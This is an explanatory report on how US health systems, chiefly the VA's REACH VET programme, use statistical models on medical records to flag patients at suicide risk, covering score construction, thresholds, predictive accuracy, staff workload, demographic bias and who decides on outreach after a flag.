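# Who decides on outreach when an algorithm flags a patient for suicide risk

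## How a model flags a patient and what people decide next

Some health systems in the United States run statistical models on patients' medical records to estimate who is at raised risk of suicide. When a patient's estimate passes a set score or rank, called the threshold, the model flags the patient to staff, who decide what to do. Often they choose outreach, which is contact that the health system starts, such as a phone call the patient did not ask for. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, has done this since 2017 through its REACH VET programme, which each month flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. Kaiser Permanente, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health, which serve the general public, helped to develop a similar model from their own patients' records.

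At a House subcommittee hearing on VA's use of artificial intelligence on 15 September 2025, Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how VA would keep people involved in suicide prevention. Evan Carey, acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, answered that clinicians control the care veterans receive. Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025) reports that after a model flags a veteran, someone at VA reaches out to the veteran "or first reviews the information and decides if outreach is necessary."

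Health systems can respond to a flag in two ways. Under contact by default, every flag leads to a call, and the caller decides only what to say and when. Under review before outreach, a clinician first reads the patient's record and can decide against contact. Both designs have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the model's output affects anyone. Contact by default leads to unnecessary calls, while a reviewer who wrongly decides against contact leaves a patient without a call that might have helped.

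The official transcript, the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "where it first reviews" instead, which would make review part of every case. That phrase is ungrammatical and probably a transcription error. Either way, VA's tools differ on this point. With REACH VET, clinicians re-evaluate the patient's care, but outreach is close to the default. By September 2021, they were attempting it in 99% of cases, according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, slides from VA's Office of Suicide Prevention. Another VA tool, still in development in 2024, searches clinicians' notes for particular risk factors. It is meant to alert a clinician, who then reads the notes that led to the alert, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions*.

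### Why health systems turned to models

About 45% of people who die by suicide see a clinician in their last month of life, and most do in their last year, according to earlier research cited by Angerhofer, Cruz and colleagues (2025) in a report for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their own data cover 683 patients of three health systems who died by suicide. In the year before death, 62.5% had a primary care visit, but only 24.6% had specialty mental health care. A prevention effort confined to psychiatric clinics would therefore have missed about three quarters of them.

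A recent visit is an opportunity, but it is weak evidence of suicide risk. In the case–control study *Primary care consultation patterns before suicide*, 86.1% of those who died by suicide had consulted primary care in their last year, and so had 77.3% of the comparison patients. Clinicians need another way to identify patients at risk, and the obvious one is to ask patients directly.

Most health systems that ask patients about suicidal thoughts use the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Its last question, item 9, asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, and patients answer on a scale from "not at all" to "nearly every day". *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the study behind the Kaiser Permanente, HealthPartners and Henry Ford model, cites earlier work in which patients who answered "nearly every day" were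 seven times as likely to attempt suicide within 90 days as those who answered "not at all". But a third of the attempts and deaths occurred among patients who reported no such thoughts. In VA, 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on the item, according to McCarthy's slides. The two figures are not directly comparable, because VA's counts only deaths and comes from a different population, but both show that the question misses a large group of patients who go on to attempt or die by suicide.

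Some of these patients hide their intentions. The review *Suicide Crisis Syndrome* reports that up to 75% of people who died by suicide had explicitly denied suicidal intent. Others answer truthfully, but Angerhofer and colleagues point out that some people have suicidal thoughts only a short time before an attempt, so an honest "not at all" at a routine visit can soon be out of date. The wording is also a problem because item 9 combines two questions and, according to *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, neither directly asks whether patients want to end their lives.

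By 2013 VA already had suicide prevention coordinators, a crisis line, staff training and a way of marking the records of patients with known suicidal behaviour. Researchers also knew many risk factors, but most were only weakly associated with suicide on their own. In *Predictive modeling and concentration of the risk of suicide*, McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues (2015) used VA records to test a model that combined risk factors, as a supplement to ongoing care. Such a model can only score people who have records, however much it is refined. VA told Nextgov that around 60% of veterans who died by suicide had received no VA health care in the two years before their deaths.

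### From the record to a score

Ruth is a fictional 47-year-old patient. Her record shows a depression diagnosis from three years ago, a suicide attempt eight months ago, an emergency department visit for mental health six weeks ago and a prescription last month for a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. At today's appointment she answers "not at all" to item 9.

Researchers have to convert that history into numbers before a model can use it. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes how they did this for almost 20 million visits by about 3 million patients in seven health systems. They turned each patient's record into yes-or-no indicators, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Many events had three overlapping indicators, covering the past 90 days, the past year and the past five years. Ruth's attempt is coded 1 for the past year and the past five years,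 but 0 for the past 90 days. A recent event therefore counts several times, and its influence decreases in steps as time passes.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then gives each indicator a weight and adds the weights up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days, each x is an indicator, each b is its weight, and b₀ is the starting value for someone with no indicators. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding a weight multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For example, a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles them. The weights below are invented to show the arithmetic.

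| Entry in Ruth's record | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.5 |
| Depression diagnosis, past five years | +0.8 |
| Suicide attempt, past five years | +0.6 |
| Suicide attempt, past year | +0.9 |
| Mental health emergency visit, past 90 days | +0.7 |
| Benzodiazepine prescription, past 90 days | +0.6 |
| Total | −2.9 |

A total of −2.9 converts to a probability of about 5.2%, compared with 0.15% for the starting value alone. If nothing new happens for three months, the emergency visit and the prescription drop out of their 90-day windows and Ruth's score falls to about 1.5%.

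The remaining problem is how to choose the weights. The researchers had 313 candidate predictors, and ordinary regression would give every one of them some weight, including those that happened to line up with suicide attempts in this particular set of records by chance. A penalised regression charges for each weight. It looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

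A predictor stays in the model only if it reduces the error by more than its weight adds to the penalty. Otherwise, its weight shrinks to exactly zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it by cross-validation: they split the data into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, checked it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for checking. For attempts after a mental health visit, 94 predictors remained. The researchers then re-estimated the remaining weights, because the penalty shrinks even good predictors' weights towards zero, and tested the result on the 35% of visits they had held back.

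VA also pruned its model, which used 381 variables in a 2015 test. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) found in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients* that a penalised model with 61 variables did about as well, and VA adopted it. Kessler explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that as variables are added, accuracy rises, flattens and eventually starts to fall. In June 2025, VA replaced this version with REACH VET 2.0, which adds factors such as military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence.

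The model's weights describe only associations. A recent benzodiazepine prescription raises Ruth's score, but the researchers in the seven-system study think it is more likely a marker of risk than a cause. A clinician who stopped the prescription to lower the score would be misreading the model.

### From the flag to care

Ruth's health system has set its threshold at 5%, so her 5.2% produces a flag. Under a rank-based threshold like VA's, the result would also depend on other patients' scores, so the same record could be flagged at one facility and not at another. Someone just under such a threshold may still be in considerable danger. For this reason, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) calls unflagged patients "lower risk" rather than "low risk".

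A flag can reach staff as an entry on a list or as a message during a visit. A message that the clinician must answer or dismiss before continuing is called an interruptive alert. Ruth's flag goes onto a list, and a nurse opens her record the next morning.

The nurse starts with Ruth's statistical risk, the risk a model estimates from a patient's records. If the model is well calibrated, about one in twenty patients with a score like hers will attempt suicide within 90 days, but the nurse can't tell from the score whether Ruth will be one of them. The nurse then reads in a note from last week that Ruth's sister has died. Bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship all affect suicide risk, and the seven-system model had no data on any of them. (In *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, VA researchers Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026) test whether the text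 of clinicians' notes improves the VA score.) The nurse can now judge Ruth's clinical risk, the risk a clinician believes is present after reading the record or speaking with the patient. The nurse judges it to be higher than the score suggests. If a note had instead described a long appointment yesterday with a therapist who knows Ruth well, the nurse might have judged that a call would add nothing.

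The nurse phones Ruth, who is free to decline but agrees to talk. A clinician takes her through the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. When VA uses it as a screen, a yes to any of four questions about plans and intent counts as positive, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025). Ruth says that the thoughts have come back since the funeral. She and the clinician write a safety plan, which lists her warning signs, steps that help her cope and people she can call, and the clinician moves her next appointment forward. The seven-system researchers suggested a structured assessment for patients above 5% and a safety plan for those above 10%. Ruth's score alone would have led only to the interview, and she has a safety plan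 because of what she told the clinician.

Later sections use two measures to evaluate flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the predicted event in the stated period, and sensitivity is the share of all patients with the event whom the model had flagged. Suppose a model scores 10,000 patients and flags 100, and 20 of the 10,000 go on to attempt suicide, including 5 of the flagged patients. Its positive predictive value is 5 in 100, or 5%, and its sensitivity is 5 in 20, or 25%. The 95 flagged patients who made no attempt are false positives, and the 15 patients who attempted suicide but were not flagged are false negatives.

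Positive predictive value is low largely because suicide is rare. *Suicide risk assessment* cites a study of the PHQ-9 in which 1 in 3,000 people who reported no suicidal thoughts died by suicide, compared with 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts almost every day. The second group's risk was ten times as high but still only about 0.3%. Harris and colleagues put the positive predictive value of REACH VET for deaths within 30 days at about 0.05%.

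Review before outreach can improve only one of these two measures. A good reviewer removes false positives, so a larger share of calls goes to people who need them. But the reviewer never sees the at-risk patients the model missed, so cannot add them to the call list. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a flagged patient, one more person who needed a call doesn't get one.

### Four decisions under one name

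"Human in the loop" can refer to four separate decisions, and a health system may leave some to staff and settle others by rule.

When a model flags a patient, someone has to decide whether to look at the patient's record, unless policy requires staff to open every flagged record. Staff can leave a list of flagged patients unread, and a busy clinician can dismiss an alert without opening the record.

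Carey's two designs differ on the decision whether to contact a patient. This decision also gives the clearest example of an override, which is a person's decision to act against what the model's output suggests. The nurse could have left Ruth off the call list, or phoned a patient the model had not flagged.

The caller usually decides what to say. Matthew Miller, then VA's executive director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that REACH VET conversations have no script. A caller can tell the patient about the elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help.

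The choice of care depends on the conversation with the patient, the services available and what the patient will accept. The score is least useful for this decision because it ranks patients without identifying what is wrong. Carey's assurance that clinicians control veterans' care applies best to this decision, and it would be true even if staff had no say over who gets a call.

Staff can also have formal authority over a decision but hardly use it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias means following the system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If Ruth had scored 4.8%, the nurse would not have received a flag, and a clinician who was reassured by the lack of a flag might not have asked about her sister.

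## Choosing how many patients to flag

Ruth's flag depended on her health system's choice of a 5% threshold. The threshold also determines how many records the nurse has to read. Lowering it catches more of the patients who will attempt suicide, but it adds proportionally more patients who won't, so a flag is weaker evidence that a patient is at risk.

### Three health systems, three thresholds

VA flags the 0.1% of patients ranked highest for risk at each of 141 facilities, out of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, counted between about 6,300 and 6,600 flagged veterans a month in the programme's first two years, or about 45 per facility, with more at the large ones. Flagging by rank fixes the workload in advance, so the list would stay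 the same length even if every veteran's risk doubled, but the level of risk at which a veteran is flagged can change.

Kaiser Permanente Washington used an estimated probability instead. In its pilot at a mental health clinic, the model flagged upcoming appointments when a patient's estimated risk of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days was at least 3% (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022, *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*). *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* describes the same pilot as flagging the top 5%. Both descriptions can be right if the top 5% began at a score of about 3%, which is plausible because 5.4% of patients in that tier attempted suicide within 90 days in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the study that produced the model.

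Over three and a half months, the model flagged 161 of the clinic's 4,789 encounters, or about 11 a week. In 57 of them, the patient had also reported frequent thoughts of self-harm on item 9, and the clinic's rule already called for a C-SSRS interview. Interviewing the patient at every flagged encounter would therefore add about seven interviews a week.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which later tested its flags in a trial, set its cut-off at an estimated 2% risk of an attempt within 30 days. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports on 296 days when the model ran in the background on inpatient, emergency and day-surgery visits, before any clinician saw a flag. In settings where staff did not already screen every patient, 10% of scores were above the 2% cut-off, and those scores preceded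 29 of the 58 recorded attempts. In settings with universal screening, about 30% of scores were above roughly the same cut-off, and they preceded 21 of 45 attempts. A probability threshold lets the workload vary, and here the share of visits flagged was about three times as high in settings with universal screening.

The Vanderbilt counts also show that a score above a 2% threshold can correspond to a much lower actual risk. In the settings without universal screening, only 0.45% of the scores above the threshold, or about one in 225, preceded an attempt. A nurse who took the flag to mean "at least one in fifty" would have overestimated the risk more than fourfold. The researchers had expected a mismatch like this because they built the model on a sample with far more suicide attempts than a hospital normally sees. They used the first five months of results to correct the later scores. A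 health system that adopts a probability threshold has to keep checking scores against outcomes, or its staff will misread the risk.

In the table below, the VA accuracy figures come from Harris and colleagues, the Kaiser figures from the model's original seven-system study, and the Vanderbilt figures from the settings without universal screening.

| | VA (REACH VET) | Kaiser Permanente Washington | Vanderbilt |
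|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a score | All recent patients, monthly | Patients with a mental health appointment | Patients arriving for hospital, emergency or day-surgery care |
| Threshold | Top 0.1% at each facility | 3% estimated risk, or about the top 5% | 2% estimated risk |
| Event counted | Death by suicide within 30 days | Attempt within 90 days | Attempt within 30 days |
| Positive predictive value | 0.054% | 5.4% | 0.45% |
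| Sensitivity | 1.9% | 43% | 50% |

These columns can't be used to rank the models, because deaths are far rarer than attempts and the Kaiser and Vanderbilt figures cover only people who came in for care. When Harris and colleagues counted attempts and deaths together for the same flagged veterans, the positive predictive value rose from 0.054% to 5.2% and the sensitivity from 1.9% to 14.5%. By that count, VA's flagged patients were about as likely to have an event within 30 days as Kaiser's were within 90.

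### How many contacts it takes to prevent one death

The number of people a health system must contact to prevent one death depends on two quantities:

contacts per death prevented = 1 / (death rate among flagged patients × share of those deaths that outreach prevents)

In the 2021 evaluation by McCarthy and colleagues, about 85 of 30,288 flagged veterans (0.28%, or roughly 1 in 357) died by suicide within six months. Nobody knows with any confidence what share of such deaths outreach prevents. If it prevents a tenth, VA would have to contact about 3,570 people to prevent one death, and contacting the whole group would prevent eight or nine.

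In the same evaluation, 0.16% of veterans ranked just below the threshold, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, died by suicide within six months. Under the same assumption, extending outreach to this tier would take 6,250 contacts to prevent one death. The true figure may be a little lower, because the researchers left out anyone who moved up into the top tier during those six months. Even so, each additional death prevented takes more contacts than the one before, so the average for the whole list understates how many contacts it would take to prevent one more death by extending the list.

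The case for outreach looks much stronger when attempts are counted as well as deaths. Within 30 days, 5.2% of patients in the top tier attempt suicide or die by it. If we again assume that outreach prevents a tenth of these events, preventing one takes about 190 contacts.

Comparisons with other kinds of screening need care. Walsh and colleagues found one suicide attempt for every 271 patients in their highest-risk group at Vanderbilt. They called this feasible, pointing out that cholesterol screening, when introduced, had a figure of 418 people per cardiac death prevented. But 271 is the number of patients flagged for each attempt that happens. The number flagged for each attempt prevented is 271 divided by the fraction of attempts the intervention prevents. If it prevents a tenth, the number is 2,710. Contacting patients might still be worthwhile if it is inexpensive and does little harm,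 but the comparison with cholesterol screening is less favorable.

### The patients below the threshold

In the five months of 2018 that Harris and colleagues studied, an average of 179 VA patients a month died by suicide. Between three and four of them, or 1.9%, were in the flagged group. Kessler gave Government Executive a similar estimate, that the top 0.1% account for 2% to 3% of suicides in VA.

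The positive predictive value is low partly because flags far outnumber deaths. With about 6,300 flags and 180 deaths a month, even a perfect model would have a positive predictive value of only 2.8%. That model could still reach 100% sensitivity, because the list is long enough to include all 180 people, so the low sensitivity reflects both a short list and a weak model.

The obvious remedy is to flag more patients. Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, looked up the REACH VET scores of 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. Of these patients, 9.4% had scores in the top 1%, a group ten times as large as the one VA contacts. For the top 5%, Levis and colleagues quote VA's own modellers, who put the share of deaths at 24% over a year. The table applies those percentages to VA's 6.3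 million patients, with an assumed 15 minutes for a reviewer to read each record.

| Tier | Patients flagged | Per facility | Share of suicides in the tier | Reading time per facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6,300 | 45 | 1.9% | 11 hours |
| Top 1% | 63,000 | 445 | 9.4% | 111 hours |
| Top 5% | 314,000 | 2,230 | 24% | 557 hours |

The three shares come from different years, periods and versions of the model, so comparisons between them are rough. Going from the top 0.1% to the top 5% makes the list 50 times as long and includes about 13 times as many deaths. If the longer list were new each month, an average facility would need three or four people reading records full time, before anyone made a call. Reviewers would also read more records for each death in the following month. They read about 1,850 per death in the top 0.1%, and would read about 7,300 in the top 5% if the 24%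 share held from month to month.

VA's staff are already stretched at the current threshold. Some suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep pursuing veterans who didn't respond. VA's modellers wrote in 2015 that reducing suicide substantially would mean reaching the top 5%, but that a comprehensive approach for so many people would take enormous resources. They called for research into less intensive help that a health system could realistically give to patients at moderate risk.

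The number of flags also depends on how a system handles repeat flags for the same patient. Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, applied the seven-system model to a year of mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. With the threshold at the top 5%, clinicians would have faced a median of 162 flagged visits a day, compared with 14 at the top 1% and 4 at the top 0.5%. Counting only each patient's first visit reduced the 162 to 2. Most of the load came from the same people returning, so a rule such as "no second flag within a month of an assessment" might save more staff time than a higher threshold, but it could also suppress flags for a patient who was getting worse.

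VA's lists have many repeats too. According to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), REACH VET had identified more than 130,000 veterans by September 2025. Its lists have included about 6,300 names a month since early 2017, so the average flagged veteran must have appeared on roughly five of them.

Another option is to keep the list short but draw it from a different population. Kessler, describing research still under way, told Government Executive that if VA applied another model only to veterans who had recently been in hospital, it would find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort. Such a list would miss everyone who hadn't recently been in hospital.

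Tailoring the model to a high-risk group has so far brought only small gains. Veterans involved with the criminal legal system are 0.8% of VA patients but made up 11.8% of the flagged group, even though the model had no direct indicator of legal involvement. When Meerwijk and colleagues retrained the model on these veterans, its positive predictive value rose by 0.7 percentage points. The retrained model correctly flagged about five more patients a month who attempted suicide, but it did not predict more deaths.

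### REACH VET 2.0

A 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health* describes the model that VA has used since June 2025, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the work. The developers trained the model on data from more than 7 million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. It has 650 predictors, up from 61 in the previous version. These include clinical and demographic details and characteristics of the area where the veteran lives. The model uses ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models.

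The Oak Ridge summary reports that the new model identifies cases better and concentrates more of the risk in the flagged group, but it gives no figures for either, so the new model's sensitivity can't be compared with the old model's 1.9%. REACH VET was already running for most of the new model's training period, so some of the veterans in the data had received outreach because of an earlier flag. If outreach prevented some of their attempts, a model trained on those years could learn to score similar patients too low. Harris and colleagues judged such effects to be minimal in their own 2018 data, so the distortion is probably small.

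The switch to an ensemble makes it harder for reviewers to see why a patient was flagged. With a weighted sum like Ruth's, a nurse could see which entries had raised the score. An ensemble with 650 predictors has no single list of weights, so VA needs a separate method to explain a flag.

### Whom the predictors favour

VA rebuilt the model partly in response to criticism. In 2024 The Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported that the first version gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but had no equivalent for any group of women. That version also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. The suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

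A model trained on deaths in a mostly male population tends to produce this result even if no one intends it. Men die by suicide more often than women, so being male improves the prediction, and the model has few deaths among women from which to learn their risk factors. Women were 7.0% of the flagged veterans in the 2021 evaluation, compared with 7.5% of those in the tier just below. The outcome a health system chooses to predict also matters. Kaiser's model predicts suicide attempts, and 70% of the encounters it flagged in the Washington pilot were with women, though women also made up most of that clinic's patients.

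REACH VET 2.0 includes both factors, but they can help only if someone has recorded them. According to Military.com, one in three women veterans has told a VA clinician about military sexual trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest the true proportion may be more than two in three. If so, about half of the women whose scores should be higher because of this trauma have no record of it.

The new version also drops race and ethnicity, which the old one used, because of concern that the old model identified a smaller share of the deaths among some minority groups. In the data from Levis and colleagues, 10.1% of White patients who died by suicide had been in the top 1%, compared with 7.2% of Native American or Pacific Islander patients and 5.9% of Black patients. The gap by age was wider, with 13.1% for those aged 18 to 34 and 1.8% for those aged 75 and over.

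Removing race from the predictors may not close the gap, because the gap can have other causes. Levis and colleagues found that patients with lower scores used less mental health care and had more missing data. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021) gives similar reasons why models of suicide death perform worse in some racial and ethnic groups. People in these groups are less likely to receive a diagnosis or treatment, and officials may wrongly record some of their suicides as accidents. These differences in care and records still affect a model that doesn't use race, and the neighbourhood data in REACH VET 2.0 can partly act as a proxy for race. The Oak Ridge summary reports equitable performance across demographic groups, which is the right thing to test, but again gives no figures.

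Kaiser's institute audited the attempt model in use in Washington and found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance. Vanderbilt's current model, which *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* describes as having more than 800 predictors, includes race and ethnicity. In the 2021 test of Vanderbilt's model, there was one attempt for every 176 Black patients in the highest-risk group and one for every 373 White patients. Flags were therefore right more often for Black patients, which could be an advantage for them or could mean that the model underestimated their risk, so that a Black patient had to be in more danger than a White patient to get the same flag. Only 18 Black patients in the study attempted suicide, too few to show which explanation is right.

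### Whether prediction is good enough to use

Researchers disagree about whether any of these models should guide care. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) gives prediction qualified support. The review found 167 published models, but researchers had tested only 14 on patients outside the original data. Every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias, most often because it evaluated the model's performance poorly or included too few cases. Still, the review found that five models predicted well on new patients. It highlights OxMIS, developed for people with severe mental illness, and the Simon models, from the seven-system study behind the Kaiser pilot.

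"Predicted well" here refers mainly to the C-index, which is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a patient who went on to have the event than to one who did not. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance. The median C-index in the tests on new patients was 0.81. In Northern California, the seven-system model reached 0.82. With the threshold at the top 5%, its sensitivity was 41.3% and its positive predictive value was 6.4%. A model can therefore rank patients well even when more than nine in ten of those it flags do not go on to have the event.

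In *Suicide risk assessment*, Tobias Teismann, Wilco Janssen and Henriëtte Heering argue that this weakness is structural, so better methods are unlikely to remove it. They cite a calculation for an imaginary test that correctly classifies 99% of the people who will die by suicide and 99% of those who won't. If the test were applied to the whole US population, where about 13 in 100,000 die by suicide, 98.7% of its positive results would be wrong. They also cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which 5.5% of high-risk psychiatric patients died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the others. However, 44% of the deaths were among patients who had not been labelled high-risk.

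Clinicians do no better, on the evidence of another meta-analysis that the three authors cite. Of the patients who harmed themselves after leaving hospital, clinicians had judged 70% not to be at risk. This weakens the case for replacing models with clinical judgement, which Seyedsalehi and colleagues say health services otherwise rely on to allocate scarce care. It also matters for review before outreach, because a reviewer who takes a patient off the list on a general impression may be replacing one weak prediction with another. The reviewer's advantage is knowing specific facts that the model lacks, such as the death of Ruth's sister.

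The two sides are closer than they first appear. Teismann and colleagues object to using predictions to decide what happens to an individual patient, as when a low-risk label leads to no follow-up or a high-risk label leads to restrictions on someone's freedom. They accept that models may help identify groups for extra prevention or allocate resources. Using a list to offer patients an additional phone call is close to that. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence is stricter about people who have harmed themselves, and advises against using risk categories to decide who should be offered treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply that the evidence review behind this advice included only two studies.

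If a flag can only add care, a low threshold is defensible as far as staffing allows, because a false positive leads to a call and perhaps some distress. But if staff do less for patients who aren't flagged, the fact that 98% of VA deaths occurred outside the top tier is a reason not to use the model at all.

### A week's warning

Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, much faster than medical records do. In September 2026, Matthew Nock's team at Harvard published a study that used smartphone surveys to forecast suicide attempts a week ahead. These surveys can detect a bad week that would never appear in a prescription record.

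A shorter forecast makes the base-rate problem worse. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals and, at a fixed level of accuracy, estimated about 77 false positives for each correct prediction of suicide over a year, 220 over a month and 660 over a week. Some of those errors matter less for outreach than for a decision to keep someone in hospital. A patient who will die by suicide in three months counts as a false positive in a one-week forecast, but a call this week might still help.

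Attempts are more common than deaths, so forecasting them is more practical. Suppose a team follows 1,000 patients with the same risk as VA's flagged veterans. About 12 of them will attempt or die by suicide in a given week. Suppose also that a new forecast each week flags 100 patients and catches half of those 12. That catch rate is a guess, not a finding of Nock's team. Each list would contain six people in real danger and 94 false positives, and staff could not tell from the score which were which.

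REACH VET's monthly list could not deliver such warnings in time, because most of the forecasts would expire before the next list came out. Staff would have to read new flags every day, including weekends, and would have little time to review the record carefully before calling. If they couldn't reach a patient at the first attempt, they would have days to try again, rather than the weeks a 90-day forecast allows. The system would also need a rule for patients who stop answering the surveys, since some will have lost interest and others may be in crisis.

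## Assigning the decision to contact a patient

Patients whose risk scores pass a threshold are put on a list, but none of them gets a call until a particular person takes on the job. Depending on the health system, that person may have treated the patient for years or never have spoken to them. Health systems also differ on whether that person can decide that a patient doesn't need a call.

### How a REACH VET flag reaches a clinician

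The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed VA's guidance on REACH VET and interviewed officials at seven facilities. Its report *Veteran Suicide* (2022) lists seven required steps between the flag and the finished paperwork. A coordinator carries out four, and a clinician, whom VA calls the provider, carries out three.

Each month, VA staff run the model and post each facility's list on a dashboard, an internal web page. In June 2021, the lists at the seven facilities had between 16 and 46 names. Each facility director must appoint a REACH VET coordinator, who opens the dashboard, chooses a provider for each veteran, notifies that provider and documents this in the veteran's record. Under VA guidance, the coordinator has a week to do this.

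If the veteran is already in mental health care, the coordinator assigns the decision to the mental health provider. Otherwise it goes to the primary care provider or to mental health staff. The choice can be harder when the veteran is not in mental health care. One facility official told GAO that the model flags people with a new cancer diagnosis because they spend so much time in hospital, but that they have no contact with mental health services. The official thought REACH VET could help these veterans the most. The clinicians who see them most often are treating the cancer, so the coordinator may have to choose someone who barely knows them.

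The provider has the following week to review the record, contact the veteran and write a note. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' programme overview, *REACH VET* (2018), the provider should consider all of the veteran's care, including other clinicians' services, go over diagnoses and treatment plans, screen again if necessary, and make sure the veteran can get the services they have asked for. The provider then considers additions such as a safety plan or closer monitoring of stressful events. VA recommended these measures but did not require any of them, because there was little evidence about what helps people whose risk has been identified only statistically.

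A provider who knows the veteran can review the case with more knowledge and will probably have an easier phone call. But that provider is partly judging their own work, and may be slow to see what is missing from a treatment plan they designed.

The provider records all this in a templated note, a form with set entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Update_2_0_310 Clinical Reminders VA-REACH VET Updates Install Guide* (2023) lists the entries. The form has separate entries for discussing statistical risk with the veteran and for discussing clinical risk, and the provider can also record that no change in care is needed. Other entries cover a voicemail, a missed call and a letter. If the veteran is in jail, the provider confirms on the form that they have contacted the local Veterans Justice Program to plan for release. Coordinators can transfer a veteran to another facility, and the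 form records whether that facility accepts.

The dashboard takes its data from these notes, so it can show that a provider documented a re-evaluation of care, but not how carefully the provider read the record. Managers can see which steps staff have completed at the national, regional and facility levels, and for each veteran.

### Whether the provider can decide against a call

Carey told Congress that a person at VA either reaches out to the flagged veteran or first reviews the information and decides whether outreach is necessary. But VA policy gives the provider almost no discretion over whether to reach out after a veteran's first REACH VET flag. The provider must review the veteran's care and contact the veteran, but can decide how to make contact and what to offer.

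These duties date from an August 2016 VA memorandum and the guidance that followed it. GAO also cites VHA Directive 1160.07, issued in May 2021, which makes VA's mental health and suicide prevention office responsible for ensuring that staff use data systems to identify and re-evaluate veterans at statistical risk. The 2023 guide repeats the requirement to contact newly flagged veterans. McCarthy's slides on the June 2025 launch of REACH VET 2.0 still list outreach among the provider's steps, with no option to skip it.

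When a veteran is newly flagged, the coordinator uses a standard note to ask the provider to re-evaluate the veteran's care and reach out. If the same veteran appears on a later list, the coordinator uses a different standard note to inform the provider "so that they can determine whether any additional steps" are clinically indicated. The provider checks whether someone completed the required steps the first time and whether anything has changed since, and then decides whether to call.

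Most flags are repeats. GAO counted 351,234 flags for 98,814 different veterans between February 2017 and June 2021. The other 252,420 flags, or 72%, were for veterans the model had already flagged, and more than 1,400 veterans had more than 20 flags each. A clinician therefore decides whether outreach is necessary for nearly three quarters of REACH VET flags, as Carey described, while policy determines this for the 28% that are first-time flags.

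Most of the patients on any list were on an earlier one, and providers don't have to call them again, so the dashboard presumably counts attempts from earlier months toward VA's figure of 99% for attempted outreach.

Even after a first flag, a provider can now record that contacting the patient would be clinically inappropriate. The original note template, described in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Update_2_0_31 Clinical Reminders VA-REACH Install Guide* (2017), had entries for veterans who were in jail, in a residential or inpatient programme, or whom the provider could not reach. It had no entry for a provider who thought a call would do harm, although "unable to reach out" may have covered some of these cases. By May 2023 the template included an entry called "clinically inappropriate outreach". The 2023 guide gives only the entry's name, so it is unclear whether the provider has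 to explain the decision.

Suppose Ruth were a VA patient and the model had flagged her in March, before her sister's death, and again in April, after it. Her provider would have had to call her in March, but the April call would be optional, even though Ruth was in more danger by then. The second flag would look like the first because the model has no data on bereavement. Her provider would learn of the death only by opening the record and finding last week's note, and might not think to look after speaking to Ruth a month earlier.

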